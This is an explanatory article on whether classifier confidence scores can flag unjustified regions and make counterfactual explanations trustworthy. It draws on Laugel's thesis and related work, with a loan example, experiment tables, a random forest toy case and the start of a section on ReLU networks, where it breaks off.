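# Is classification confidence a reliable signal for detecting unjustified regions and producing trustworthy explanations?

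## What are unjustified regions and classification confidence?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, after training on examples labelled with their correct classes. Most classifiers also output a score, usually between 0 and 1, called classification confidence, which people read as how sure the classifier is. Unjustified regions are areas of the input space that a trained classifier assigns to a class although no training example of that class lies there. Anyone who relies on explanations of automated decisions would like a warning when an explanation comes from such a region. Laugel (2020), in *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, a doctoral thesis at Sorbonne Université, gave a reason to doubt that a low confidence score can serve as that warning. A search method built to maximise confidence still landed in unjustified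 regions, and Laugel concluded that some of them have high scores.

### One loan application

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on past customers who either repaid their loans or defaulted. It then runs every new application through the classifier and lends if the output is "will repay". The classifier is a black box to the applicant, who can see only its input and output.

A bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. In the United States, two credit statutes would require the bank to give her reasons, and *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) lists these statutes among the legal motives for this research. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation,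 an input close to the one being explained that the classifier puts in another class. It shows what change would alter the decision. Ideally the change is as small as possible, and everything else about the applicant stays the same.

Let x be the applicant, f the classifier and e the counterfactual. The search for a counterfactual minimises the distance d(x, e) while requiring that f(e) differ from f(x). Maragno et al. (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, express the second condition as a requirement that the score of e for the wanted class reach a threshold τ. With two classes and τ = 0.5, this is the ordinary decision rule. Setting a higher threshold, such as 0.9, is the simplest way to use confidence as a filter.

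The search only needs to query the classifier, so it can run after training and without the training data, which makes its explanations post-hoc. Wachter and colleagues considered it an advantage not to have to open the black box, and in many ways it is. They also conceded that their counterfactual statements describe only the beliefs of the decision-maker, human or machine, and that these beliefs need not reflect reality.

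Suppose the classifier also uses existing debt, and both features are measured in thousands of pounds, so the applicant is at (30, 10). Because of a flaw, the classifier outputs "will repay" in a small patch, for incomes from 36 to 38 and debts from 9 to 11, and "will default" everywhere around it until income reaches 45. No past customer who repaid falls inside the patch. A search for the closest change returns (36, 10), which is 6 away, instead of (45, 10), which is 15 away. The bank tells her that £36,000 would have been enough, which is true of this classifier, but if she then earns £40,000, the bank refuses her again.

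### Justified and unjustified points

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, gave a definition that separates the £36,000 answer from the £45,000 one. A counterfactual e is *justified* by a training example a if the classifier gets a right, assigns e to the same class as a, and there is a continuous path between the two that never leaves that class. In symbols, there must be a continuous function h on the interval [0, 1] with

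h(0) = a, h(1) = e, and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t in [0, 1].

The path may bend, but it may not cross a decision boundary. A decision region is a connected set of inputs that the classifier assigns to one class. e is justified exactly when its decision region contains at least one correctly classified training example, and a region that contains none is unjustified. Misclassified training examples do not count. For example, an unjustified region remains unjustified if it contains a past customer who defaulted but whom the classifier labels "will repay".

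Laugel and colleagues name two classifiers that cannot have unjustified regions. Logistic regression divides the input space in two with one flat boundary, so each class forms a single region, and one correctly classified example on each side is enough to justify every prediction on that side. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigns each point the class of its closest training example, and every point on the straight line between them has the same class, so that example justifies the prediction.

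For most other classifiers, we can't test every point on every possible path, so the practical definition replaces the path with an ε-chain. An ε-chain between e and a is a finite sequence of points that starts at e and ends at a, with each point less than a distance ε from the next. If the classifier assigns every point in the chain to the class of e, and classifies a correctly, then e is ε-justified by a.

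For example, the counterfactual e = (45, 10) is at distance 5 from a = (49, 7), a past customer who repaid and whom the classifier labels correctly. Three points between them, at (46, 9.25), (47, 8.5) and (48, 7.75), divide the path into steps of length 1.25, which is less than ε = 1.5. If the classifier outputs "will repay" at all five points, e is ε-justified. The three intermediate points are invented applicants, and Laugel stresses in the thesis that they need not come from the training set.

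The £36,000 answer fails the same test. Any chain from (36, 10) to a customer who repaid must leave the patch, and a hop shorter than 1.5 out of the patch can only land among the refusals. With ε = 8, however, the answer passes. The chain can go to (38, 10), jump 7 units to (45, 10), and then reach the customer at (49, 7). All of these points are classified "will repay", because the jump skips the strip of refusals. So a large ε can make an unjustified point look justified. If ε is very small, randomly drawn points will lie too far apart to link, so even a justified point can look unjustified.

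Laugel and colleagues set ε by drawing a large number n of random points around the input, measuring the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, and taking the largest of these distances. One outlier can inflate this value, so they run the procedure several times. A larger n maps the area in more detail and lowers the risk of missing a small region, but in the worst case the computing time grows with the square of n. The thesis also requires that the training data be labelled correctly and that the features be numerical, because there is no continuous path between categories such as "tenant" and "homeowner".

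This property is meant to distinguish explanations based on the data from those based on an artifact of the classifier. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation that no existing medical case supports would be conceptually useless and possibly very dangerous. According to the thesis, the training data represent what the user already knows and trusts, and a path that crosses no decision boundary lets her extend that trust from a known case to the counterfactual.

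That last step is the weakest part of the argument. A long path can pass through applicants who have almost nothing in common, so an unbroken class label along it is weak evidence that the classifier treats both ends "for similar reasons", which the definition is meant to capture. The converse is more convincing, because if no path exists, there is no known case to extend from.

They call unjustified regions "not harmful in the context of prediction", since a classifier has to generalise to inputs unlike those in its training set, and its guess in an area without training data may well be right. They object only to giving that guess to a person as an explanation. In their five combinations of dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of the inputs they tested had unjustified counterfactuals nearby.

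### Where the confidence score comes from

Different kinds of classifier compute the score in different ways. A neural network produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and usually turns these into confidences with the softmax function, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write as

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_k is the logit for class k. The confidence is the largest p_k. With logits of 2 for "will repay" and 0 for "will default", it comes to 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. Raise the 2 to a 4 and it becomes 0.98. Only the difference between the logits counts, so 102 against 100 also gives 0.88.

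*sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn, describes a random forest as a set of decision trees fitted on various sub-samples of the data, with their outputs averaged. Each tree applies a series of threshold tests to an input, which ends up in a final compartment called a leaf. The tree's probability for a class is the fraction of training samples in that leaf that belong to the class, and the forest's probability is the mean over the trees, according to the documentation quoted in *random forests and multi-class probability* on the scikit-learn mailing list. If every leaf holds a single class, the forest's probability is the share of trees that vote for the class, so 180 votes out of 200 give a confidence of 0.9.

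Support vector machines draw a boundary between two classes and produce a raw score that grows with distance from the boundary and has no fixed scale. Practitioners often use Platt scaling to convert this score to a number between 0 and 1. Guo and colleagues describe the method as replacing the raw score z with σ(az + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) and a and b are two numbers fitted on held-out examples. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a raw score of 2 becomes 0.95.

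Neither the softmax formula nor Platt's has a term for how much training data lies near the input. The forest does count training samples, but a leaf can cover inputs far from the samples in it.

Does a score of 0.8 deserve to be read as an 80% chance of being right? *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) warns that the largest softmax value, often taken as the confidence, is not a true probability of correctness in modern networks. The property that would license the reading is calibration. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

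P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p in [0, 1],

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Nobody can verify the equation directly on real data, as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) points out, so researchers use approximations. The usual one groups predictions with similar scores and compares the average score of each group with its accuracy.

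The probability in the formula is taken over the whole distribution of inputs and labels, so the bank's classifier could satisfy the formula and still be wrong about every applicant in one small region of the input space, provided few applicants fall there.

### Four properties that come apart

In everyday talk about classifiers, "the model knows this case" can mean at least four things. They need different information to check.

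| Property of a point | What a check requires |
|---|---|
| Justified | The classifier, the labelled training examples, and many queries between them and the point |
| Near training data | The training examples and a measure of distance |
| Correctly classified | The true class |
| Confidently classified | The classifier's score at that point |

A post-hoc explainer without the training data can fill in only the last row, confidence, which takes one query. The other three rows need information the explainer does not have. This explains most of the appeal of confidence as a warning signal.

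Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, treat nearness and justification as separate requirements, because two points can be close without any path between them inside one class. They measure nearness by dividing the distance from the counterfactual to the closest correctly classified training example of its class by the distance from that example to its own closest neighbour of the same kind. In the loan case, (45, 10) lies 5 from the customer at (49, 7). If that customer's closest fellow repayer is 4 away, the ratio is 1.25, so the counterfactual is roughly as close to a real customer as real customers are to each other.

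An unjustified region can lie where training data is dense. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* shows a random forest, trained on two measurements of iris flowers, that predicts one class in a small square deep inside the territory of another. It is also possible for a justified point to lie far from any training data. Under logistic regression, an applicant with an income of £10 million is justified because a path connects her to ordinary customers who repaid. If the classifier has learned that income favours repayment, her score will be close to 1, even though no customer in the training data is anywhere near her. A point like this can be called unsupported, which means that there is little or no training data around it, whether or not it is justified.

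A justified point can still be misclassified. In an appendix to the thesis, Laugel trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits until it reached 99% accuracy on the test set. He then made 1,000 adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the network assigns them to a different digit. For each one, he found the closest training image that the network correctly assigned to the new digit, and queried the network at 10,000 points on the straight line between the two. In all 1,000 cases, the network assigned every point to the new digit, so by this test every misclassified image was justified. Laugel concluded that justification is not enough to make a counterfactual relevant and cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. The experiment was small and covered only one kind of attack on one dataset, but a single such image would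 have been enough to show that a point can be justified without being correctly classified.

An unjustified point may equally be right. An applicant who happens to fall in the £36,000 patch might repay every penny.

The word "justification" can also cause confusion. In a survey that the thesis discusses, Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton use it for anything that indicates why a prediction is good, and a confidence score is a standard example. A high score is therefore a justification in their sense, but in Laugel's sense it is at most a hint that one exists, and its reliability is an empirical question.

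### What makes an explanation trustworthy

The loan case shows why "trustworthy" needs to be split into more precise requirements. An explanation should first be faithful to the model, meaning that the classifier's output changes if the applicant makes the stated change. The advice to earn £36,000 meets this requirement. Any counterfactual does so at the exact point it names, because the search accepts only points in another class. This minimal faithfulness does not extend to the lesson the applicant is likely to draw, that more income helps.

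The counterfactual should also be grounded in data. It should at least be justified, and preferably also plausible, meaning that it resembles real customers who repaid. The £36,000 advice is not grounded in data. The applicant with £10 million is justified but not plausible.

Banks retrain their classifiers, and a person may need years to raise her income by half, so the model that judges her second application may not be the one that refused her first. Here, an explanation is stable if the change it recommends still alters the decision after the bank retrains on a fresh sample, or on the same data from a different random start. Laugel and colleagues instead use "stability" to mean that similar inputs to one fixed classifier should get similar explanations. The definition of justification does not guarantee that an unjustified region will disappear after retraining, and a justified counterfactual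 can also end up on the wrong side of the boundary if the boundary moves.

Whether people trust an explanation is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust. Guo and colleagues recommend good confidence estimates partly because such estimates help to establish trustworthiness with the user, a claim that only studies of people can test. A confidence of 0.97 printed next to the £36,000 advice might well make the applicant more inclined to believe it, even though the bank would still refuse her at £40,000.

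## What did the experiments that raised the doubt find?

Laugel's doubt about confidence rests on two procedures that he and his co-authors published in 2019. Local Risk Assessment looks for unjustified regions near an input, regardless of which method is used to explain it. Vulnerability Evaluation checks whether a counterfactual returned by a particular method is justified. Both procedures need the training data, which a post-hoc explainer does not have, so they can be used to evaluate explainers but not to replace them.

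### Searching the neighbourhood of an input

Local Risk Assessment first sets how far from the input to search. Among the training examples that the classifier correctly assigns to the other class, Laugel and colleagues find the one closest to the input and call it a₀. They then draw a ball centered on the input with a₀ on its edge. A search for a close counterfactual need not go outside this ball, because a₀ is itself a justified counterfactual. For the refused loan applicant at (30, 10), if a₀ is the customer at (49, 7), the radius is 19.2.

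The procedure next draws n random points uniformly inside the ball, queries the classifier at each one, and keeps those it assigns to the class of a₀. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups the kept points. With the settings used here, two points share a group exactly when an ε-chain of kept points connects them. With 10,000 points in the loan case, about 600 would fall in the main "will repay" region beyond £45,000 and about 34 in the small patch around £37,000. The strip of refusals between them contains no kept points, so DBSCAN puts the 600 in one group with a₀ and the 34 in another.

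The 34 could still be justified at this stage, since a decision region can extend outside the ball and reach a training example there. The procedure therefore takes the next closest correctly classified example, a₁, fills the layer between a₀'s distance and a₁'s distance with new random points, and clusters again. It labels a group justified if the group connects to a training example, and unjustified if the group gains no new points, because such a group must lie entirely inside the area already searched. The patch would be labelled unjustified after one extra layer. The procedure keeps adding layers farther out until every group has a label, and any group still growing when the training examples run out also counts as unjustified.

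Two scores summarise the result for an input x. If n_U of the points kept from the original ball turn out to be unjustified and n_J justified, then

S_x = 1 if n_U > 0 and 0 otherwise, and R_x = n_U / (n_U + n_J).

S_x indicates whether the ball contains any unjustified region, and R_x estimates what fraction of the other class's area in the ball is unjustified. For the loan applicant, S_x is 1 and R_x is 34/634, or about 0.05. Because the points are random, the reported scores are averages over ten runs.

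Too few points, or too large an ε, can hide an unjustified region. The opposite error can occur in the outer layers, which are larger than the ball but receive the same number of points, n. The points there lie further apart, so a group that does connect to a distant training example might seem to stop growing and be labelled unjustified. The thesis acknowledges that n should grow with the layers, but keeps it constant to avoid memory problems. This probably matters little for most inputs, which needed fewer than ten layers. The number of features is a bigger problem, because the n needed to cover a ball grows exponentially with it.

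### How common the regions were

Laugel and colleagues applied this procedure to held-out test data and found that between 29% and 81% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and classifier. They used a random forest of 200 trees on four datasets and added a support vector machine on one of them to check that the problem was not specific to forests. For the forest, the share of inputs with S_x = 1 was 37% on half-moons (an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents), 41% on a two-feature version of the iris flower data, 63% on Boston Housing, and 81% on ProPublica's data about defendants and reoffending. For the support vector machine, it was 29% on Boston Housing.

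That last pair suggested that the type of classifier matters a lot, so the thesis tests five types on six datasets. They are the forest, the support vector machine, XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it), naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent within each class) and k-nearest neighbours (which takes a vote among the k closest training examples). The table gives the percentage of test inputs with at least one unjustified region nearby.

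| Classifier | Half-moons | Wine | Boston Housing | German Credit | News Popularity | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 37% | 21% | 63% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| XGBoost | 5% | 15% | 62% | 93% | 86% | 61% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 2% | 15% | 25% | 92% | 68% | 73% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 8% | 29% | 76% | 72% | 50% |
| Naive Bayes | 0% | 8% | 44% | 27% | 57% | 36% |

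Random forests have the worst average across the datasets, at 63%, followed by XGBoost (54%), k-nearest neighbours (46%), support vector machines (39%) and naive Bayes (29%). Ensembles may be prone to the problem because they combine the decisions of many different weak classifiers, according to the thesis. A single decision tree has no unjustified regions, since each leaf takes its class from training examples inside it. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) also concludes that the choice of learning algorithm heavily affects the risk.

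The forest's 93% on German Credit, the dataset closest to the loan example, could reflect one large unjustified region within reach of nearly every applicant rather than hundreds of separate ones. The ball also grows with the distance to the nearest example of the other class, so the search covers a wider area around inputs in sparsely populated areas and is more likely to find an unjustified region. R_x gives some idea of size. For the forest on German Credit it averages 0.44, so for a typical applicant nearly half of the nearby area assigned to the other class is unjustified. On half-moons it averages 0.07.

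The recidivism figures cast doubt on whether more accurate classifiers are more prone to unjustified regions. The forest and the support vector machine separate the two classes about equally well, scoring 0.81 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 81% of inputs are at risk under the forest and 50% under the support vector machine. The thesis still expects some link between accuracy and unjustified regions, and points out that naive Bayes, the safest of the five classifiers, also predicts worst.

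Overfitting, in which a classifier learns the quirks of its training sample, is a better candidate, though only a partial one. In one example, a forest of three trees trained on half-moons had a small unjustified rectangle near an input, and limiting the trees to a depth of 10 instead of 14 merged the rectangle with a justified region. On Boston Housing, the average R_x rose as Laugel allowed deeper trees in a forest or narrower areas of influence around the training examples in a support vector machine. A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, however, memorises its training set but has no unjustified regions, while one with k = 3 on two iris features has some, despite an accuracy of 0.98. A user can't rule out unjustified regions just by checking that a model generalises well.

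### Three ways to look for a counterfactual

An unjustified region near an input does harm only if an explainer picks a point inside it. The experiments compare three explainers, only one of which uses the confidence score.

That one is HCLS, short for hill-climbing and local search, which Michael Lash and colleagues introduced in *Generalized Inverse Classification* (2016). It looks for the point with the highest score for the wanted class, among all points that cost no more than a budget B to reach:

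maximise p(e) subject to c(e) ≤ B,

where p(e) is the score and c(e) the cost of moving from x to e. The search tries random changes around its current position, moves in the direction that raises the score most, and repeats. In *Generalized Inverse Classification* each change affects one randomly chosen feature, by an amount drawn from a bell curve, and a projection step pulls any point that exceeds the budget back inside it. The original version can charge different prices for raising and lowering a feature. The thesis uses plain straight-line distance instead, and sets B to the distance between the input and the nearest training example that the classifier puts in the other class. This guarantees that HCLS could afford to reach at least one real example.

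Lash's team designed HCLS to improve a person's predicted outcome, and a partial improvement is useful for that purpose. It is less suited to explanation because, as the thesis acknowledges, it may get stuck on a local maximum of the score and finish at a point that is still in the original class.

*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents Growing Spheres, a method designed for a user who gets only a label from the classifier, not a score, and has no data except the input to be explained. The method fills a small ball around the input with random points. If any of them belong to the other class, it halves the radius until none do. It then samples successive thin layers outwards until it finds a point of the other class, and returns the closest such point. Finally, the full method resets as many features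 as possible to their original values to shorten the explanation. The thesis leaves this step out of its test because the reset could move the point into a different decision region.

Laugel and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method was meant to describe the classifier even when the classifier was wrong or the generated points were absurd. By that standard, the method behaves correctly when it returns the £36,000 patch. Their later work on justification is partly a criticism of their own algorithm.

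The third method, LORE-I, is the thesis's adaptation of the explainer LORE. LORE generates artificial points around the input with a genetic algorithm, labels them with the classifier, and fits a decision tree to them. It then finds the leaf of the other class that requires changing the fewest features. Since a leaf is a set of rules and the test needs a single point, LORE-I applies the required changes to the input and runs the classifier on the new point to check that the class has changed. If it hasn't, LORE-I draws random points from the leaf until the classifier assigns one to the other class.

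### What the searches returned

Vulnerability Evaluation applies the same procedure as before, but centred on the returned counterfactual. It draws a ball that reaches the nearest correctly classified training example of the counterfactual's class, samples points inside it and clusters them. If the counterfactual and the training example are not in the same cluster, it widens the search. A counterfactual that never connects to a training example counts as unjustified.

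The thesis ran this test on random forests, using only inputs with R_x of at least 0.25, a threshold it describes as arbitrary. Each method generated three counterfactuals per input. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that were justified, with the average distance from the input in brackets.

| Dataset | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.83 (0.45) | 0.67 (0.48) | 0.83 (1.19) |
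| Boston Housing | 0.86 (1.99) | 0.84 (0.84) | 1.00 (1.58) |
| German Credit | 0.65 (1.78) | 0.59 (0.82) | 1.00 (1.57) |
| News Popularity | 0.46 (1.81) | 0.30 (1.68) | 0.77 (1.74) |
| Recidivism | 0.91 (0.89) | 0.70 (0.70) | 0.98 (1.23) |
| Average | 0.74 (1.38) | 0.62 (0.90) | 0.91 (1.46) |

When HCLS explained an input with a sizeable unjustified region nearby, about one in four of its answers was unjustified. On the news data, where the task is to predict from 58 features whether an online article will be shared more than 1,400 times, more than half were unjustified. But the sampling is hardest to trust on this dataset because it has so many features.

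The recidivism row of the table needs caution because the thesis reports 0.91 for HCLS and 0.70 for Growing Spheres, whereas Laugel and colleagues had earlier reported 0.94 for both in a conference paper. The LORE-I figure is 0.98 in both publications, and the forest results for half-moons and Boston Housing are also identical. The models were trained on 70% of the data in the conference paper and 90% in the thesis, which might explain the difference, although it is odd that only one dataset and mainly one method changed. The discrepancy affects the comparison that concerns confidence, since with the earlier figures HCLS would lead Growing Spheres by 8 percentage points on average instead of 12. Among the five cases in the conference paper, the two methods tie on two, HCLS leads by 2 points on two more, and half-moons accounts for nearly all the rest of its lead.

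The methods rank in the same order on average justification as on average distance from the input. Growing Spheres stays closest to the input and is justified least often, while LORE-I goes furthest and is justified most often. The thesis presents this as a trade-off between justification and locality. A search that stops at the first change of class tends to land in any small region in its way, while one that goes deeper into the other class is more likely to end up near real examples. Laugel and colleagues suggest making explanations less local to reduce the impact of unjustified regions.

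The individual rows support the trade-off less well. HCLS went further than LORE-I on Boston Housing, German Credit and News Popularity, but was justified less often on all three. On Boston Housing it also went more than twice as far as Growing Spheres, for a gain of 2 points. Distance seems to help, but something else about LORE-I must help more. I suspect that its decision tree, fitted to a limited sample, draws coarse boundaries that miss small isolated regions, but nobody tested this.

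### Two readings of the HCLS result

The same group interpreted HCLS's performance in two ways. In the conference paper, Laugel and colleagues wrote that HCLS did slightly better than Growing Spheres because maximising confidence may lead to counterfactuals further from the input, which are more likely to avoid unjustified regions. On this reading, confidence helps only by increasing distance. The thesis, which focuses on HCLS's failures, argues that if confidence were related to justification, as could have been expected, maximising it should have kept HCLS out of unjustified regions. Since HCLS did not stay out, some of these regions may have high confidence.

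The two readings are compatible, because climbing could help on average and still fail in a quarter of cases. Neither is well established, however.

Searching for higher classification confidence does not always lead towards the data. In their workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues ran HCLS and Growing Spheres on the same iris flower, using a support vector machine with default settings. On their measure of nearness to the data, where real examples score around 1 and isolated points score higher, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and the one from HCLS scored 12.98. Across the test set, 86.7% of HCLS's counterfactuals scored between 0 and 3, and the others scored around 14. For about one flower in eight, then, the search for higher confidence ended far from the real examples. Those points were clearly unsupported, although they may well have been justified.

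In a second experiment in the same paper, Laugel and colleagues chose a setting to make the support vector machine produce two small regions with no training examples in them. For an input close to one of these regions, both HCLS, which uses the confidence score, and Growing Spheres, which ignores it, returned a point inside the region. Over the whole dataset, 17.8% of counterfactuals were unconnected to any training example.

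A more basic gap in the thesis's inference is that its test doesn't record the confidence of the returned counterfactuals, only whether each is justified and how far it lies from the input. The claim that some unjustified regions have high confidence is therefore a deduction from how HCLS works. The thesis hedges this claim with "may" in Chapter 4 but says in the closing chapter that the HCLS results highlight regions that are both unjustified and classified with high confidence, although no measurement in between supports the stronger wording.

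The deduction holds only if HCLS is good at finding high scores, but the thesis describes it as returning a local maximum. Suppose the score for "will repay" rises from 0.30 at the loan applicant's position to 0.55 inside the unjustified patch, falls to 0.40 on the far side, and then climbs to 0.90 near the customer at (49, 7). A search that moves in small steps will stop in the patch, because every small step out of it lowers the score. It returns a point with confidence 0.55, although a point with 0.90 was within its budget. A rule that rejected counterfactuals with confidence below 0.9 would have caught this one. HCLS's failure is therefore weak evidence against a confidence threshold, which is what a user would actually apply.

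Random forests make such stalls more likely. A forest's score is an average over a finite number of trees, so it stays flat over small areas and then jumps. Where the score is flat, the search has no direction to follow.

The budget could also produce low-confidence failures, even if the search were perfect. It extends just far enough to reach the nearest training example of the other class. In some cases most of that example's decision region will lie beyond the budget, leaving only a thin slice near the boundary, where scores are often modest. A perfect search could then return a point from an unjustified region with a score of only 0.6, because the best score in that slice was 0.55.

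The protocol could also make HCLS look better than it is. As described, it runs Vulnerability Evaluation on every point the method returns, and HCLS sometimes returns a point that has not changed class. The test would then look for a connection to a training example of the applicant's original class, usually find one, and record a justified counterfactual where none existed. In the half-moons row, HCLS has a shorter average distance than Growing Spheres (0.45 against 0.48), even though Growing Spheres is built to find the nearest change of class. This gives some reason to suspect the problem occurred, though random variation could also explain so small a difference.

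The test also keeps only inputs with R_x of at least 0.25, so it would have excluded the loan applicant, whose R_x is 0.05. Restricting the test to risky inputs is reasonable for finding out whether explainers can fail, but it means HCLS's average of 74% does not estimate how often its explanations are justified in ordinary use. That share is presumably higher, because HCLS is much less likely to produce an unjustified explanation when no unjustified region is nearby.

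The same cutoff allows a rough comparison between HCLS and a method that picks at random among all the points of the other class in the ball. For an input with R_x of 0.25, the random method would choose a justified point 75% of the time, and for riskier inputs less often, so it could achieve at most 75% on any of these datasets. HCLS beat that on half-moons, Boston Housing and recidivism. On German Credit, R_x averages 0.44 over all applicants and must average at least as much over the risky ones, so a random pick would be justified at most 56% of the time, compared with 65% for HCLS. On the news data, the random method could achieve at most 65%. HCLS reached only 46%, which could be better or worse than random depending on how risky the selected articles were.

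By this comparison, HCLS did better than chance on at least four of the five datasets, unless points that never changed class inflated its result. This suggests that confidence may be related to justification, but it doesn't show that confidence explains the result. HCLS also tends to return more distant points than Growing Spheres, and LORE-I did as well or better on every dataset without maximising confidence. Separating these influences would require comparing the confidence scores of justified and unjustified points at similar distances. HCLS had already queried the score at every point it returned, so recording these scores would have required no extra queries.

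## How can a classifier be confident where no training example supports it?

Laugel inferred from where a search ended that some unjustified regions have high confidence, but did not record the scores. How a classifier computes its score provides a separate check on this inference. Some classifiers can be shown by simple arithmetic to reach the maximum score in a region with no correctly classified training example, while others must give low scores far from the data.

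### Which regions a threshold can remove

Suppose an explainer accepts a counterfactual only if its confidence is at least t. Take an unjustified region U, and let M(U) be the highest confidence anywhere inside it (or the value the confidence approaches, if it never quite gets there). The threshold removes the whole of U only if

M(U) < t.

If M(U) is above t, at least one point in U passes the filter, and a search that climbs towards high scores is likely to find it. The average confidence in U doesn't matter, because one such point is enough. The filter removes every unjustified region only if t exceeds the largest M(U) among them.

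A high threshold also excludes the closest counterfactuals in justified regions. In a two-class problem with a continuous score, confidence is 0.5 along the edge of every decision region, justified or not, so a threshold of 0.9 removes the points near the edge, where those counterfactuals lie. The £45,000 answer in the loan case is on such an edge, so the bank would have to recommend a higher income.

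If the score is smooth, a small region can't have a high peak. The patch around £37,000 spans £2,000 of income, so no point in it is more than £1,000 from an edge, where the score is 0.5. If the score changes by at most L per £1,000, the peak M(U) is at most 0.5 + L. A peak of 0.9 would require the score to rise by 0.4 over £1,000 of income, which would be very steep for a credit model. A smooth classifier may therefore have many small unjustified regions that a moderate threshold would catch. This bound doesn't apply to random forests, because their scores jump.

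### An empty cell with all the votes

In a toy example, a forest of three decision trees classifies points (x, y) as red or blue. Most red training examples lie at x > 12, and all three trees vote red there. The examples at lower x are blue, except for three stray red ones: A at (3.3, 9), B at (9, 5) and C at (5.7, 1).

Each tree trains on its own random sample of the data, and *Confidence intervals for the random forest generalization error* (2021) gives the share of trees that miss any particular example as about 36.8%. With three trees, then, about one example in four ends up in the sample of exactly one tree. Suppose this happened to all three stray examples, with A only in tree 1's sample, B only in tree 2's and C only in tree 3's. Each tree isolates its stray example with two cuts on a single feature, and votes red in the whole strip between the cuts. No blue example falls in any of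 the strips. For x up to 12, the trees vote as follows:

- Tree 1 votes red for x between 3 and 5, because of A.
- Tree 2 votes red for y between 4 and 6, because of B.
- Tree 3 votes red for x between 4 and 6, because of C.

The table shows every vote, with the share of trees that agree with the prediction as the confidence.

| Point | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
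| A (3.3, 9), a red example | red | blue | blue | blue | 2/3 |
| B (9, 5), a red example | blue | red | blue | blue | 2/3 |
| C (5.7, 1), a red example | blue | blue | red | blue | 2/3 |
| (4.5, 9), no example | red | blue | red | red | 2/3 |
| (4.5, 5), no example | red | red | red | red | 1 |
| (14, 5), among the red examples | red | red | red | red | 1 |

The forest misclassifies all three stray examples. Yet it predicts red with confidence 1 in the cell where the three strips overlap (x between 4 and 5, y between 4 and 6), even though that cell contains no training examples.

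The cell is also unjustified. Its decision region includes a cross around it where only two strips overlap, and none of A, B and C lies in that cross. A path from the cell to the red examples beyond x = 12 would have to pass through x between 6 and 12, where only tree 2 can vote red, so the forest predicts blue. Therefore M(U) = 1. Even a threshold of exactly 1 would accept the cell, because its score is the same as that of a point surrounded by real red examples.

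A search for high confidence would lead into this region. From a blue input at (2, 5), the score for red starts at 1/3, rises to 2/3 when x passes 3, and reaches 1 when x passes 4. The search has then moved only 2 units, and the score cannot rise any further. If someone follows this advice but raises x past 6, the prediction goes back to blue. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a random forest's boundary, where someone who works more hours than the counterfactual specifies loses the favourable decision again.

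Real forests can have such pockets too. Laugel and colleagues ran HCLS on a three-tree forest trained on half-moons, and it returned a point inside an unjustified pocket. If the trees were grown until each leaf held a single class, the forest's confidence score in that pocket could only have been 2/3 or 1.

A forest of decision trees can assign confidence in a region with no training examples because it averages the class fractions from separate leaves, one per tree. Each leaf contains training examples, even if the region where the leaves overlap contains none. *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) describes a forest's cells as these overlaps and writes the confidence in a cell as the fraction of its training samples that belong to the class. That formula is exact for a single tree, but it would give 0/0 in an empty cell of a forest. Empty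 cells can be numerous, since 1,000 training examples can occupy at most 1,000 cells and 200 deep trees can cut the space into far more.

Three trees are very few, though, and the example changes with 200. About 126 of them would then have A in their samples. If these trees are fully grown, they all vote red at A, and the forest classifies A correctly. Suppose half of them isolate A with a strip, as above, and the other half with a tight box around it. The strip through A then gets red votes from about 32% of all trees, so most of it is blue. The same goes for a strip through B. Where the two strips cross, the share of trees voting red is

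1 − (1 − 0.316)² = 0.53,

if the trees pick their samples and cuts independently. The crossing is a red pocket, cut off from both A and B, but its confidence is only 0.53, and a threshold of 0.6 would remove it. When there are more features, more strips can meet in one place, and five of them, each in a different feature, would bring the share to 85%.

This calculation is idealised, but it suggests that a very confident unjustified region in a large forest requires many stray examples to coincide. Laugel's forests had 200 trees and plenty of unjustified regions, and the peak confidence in those regions could be anywhere from just over 0.5 to 1. The three-tree example proves that the peak can be high, but doesn't show how often it is.

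### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, make predictions with almost full confidence on inputs far enough from the origin in almost any direction.

A ReLU is the function max(0, t), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates layers of weighted sums with layers of ReLUs. As long as no ReLU switches between its two states, the whole network is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into finitely many pieces with flat sides, and on each piece the vector of logits is

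f(x) = Vx + a,

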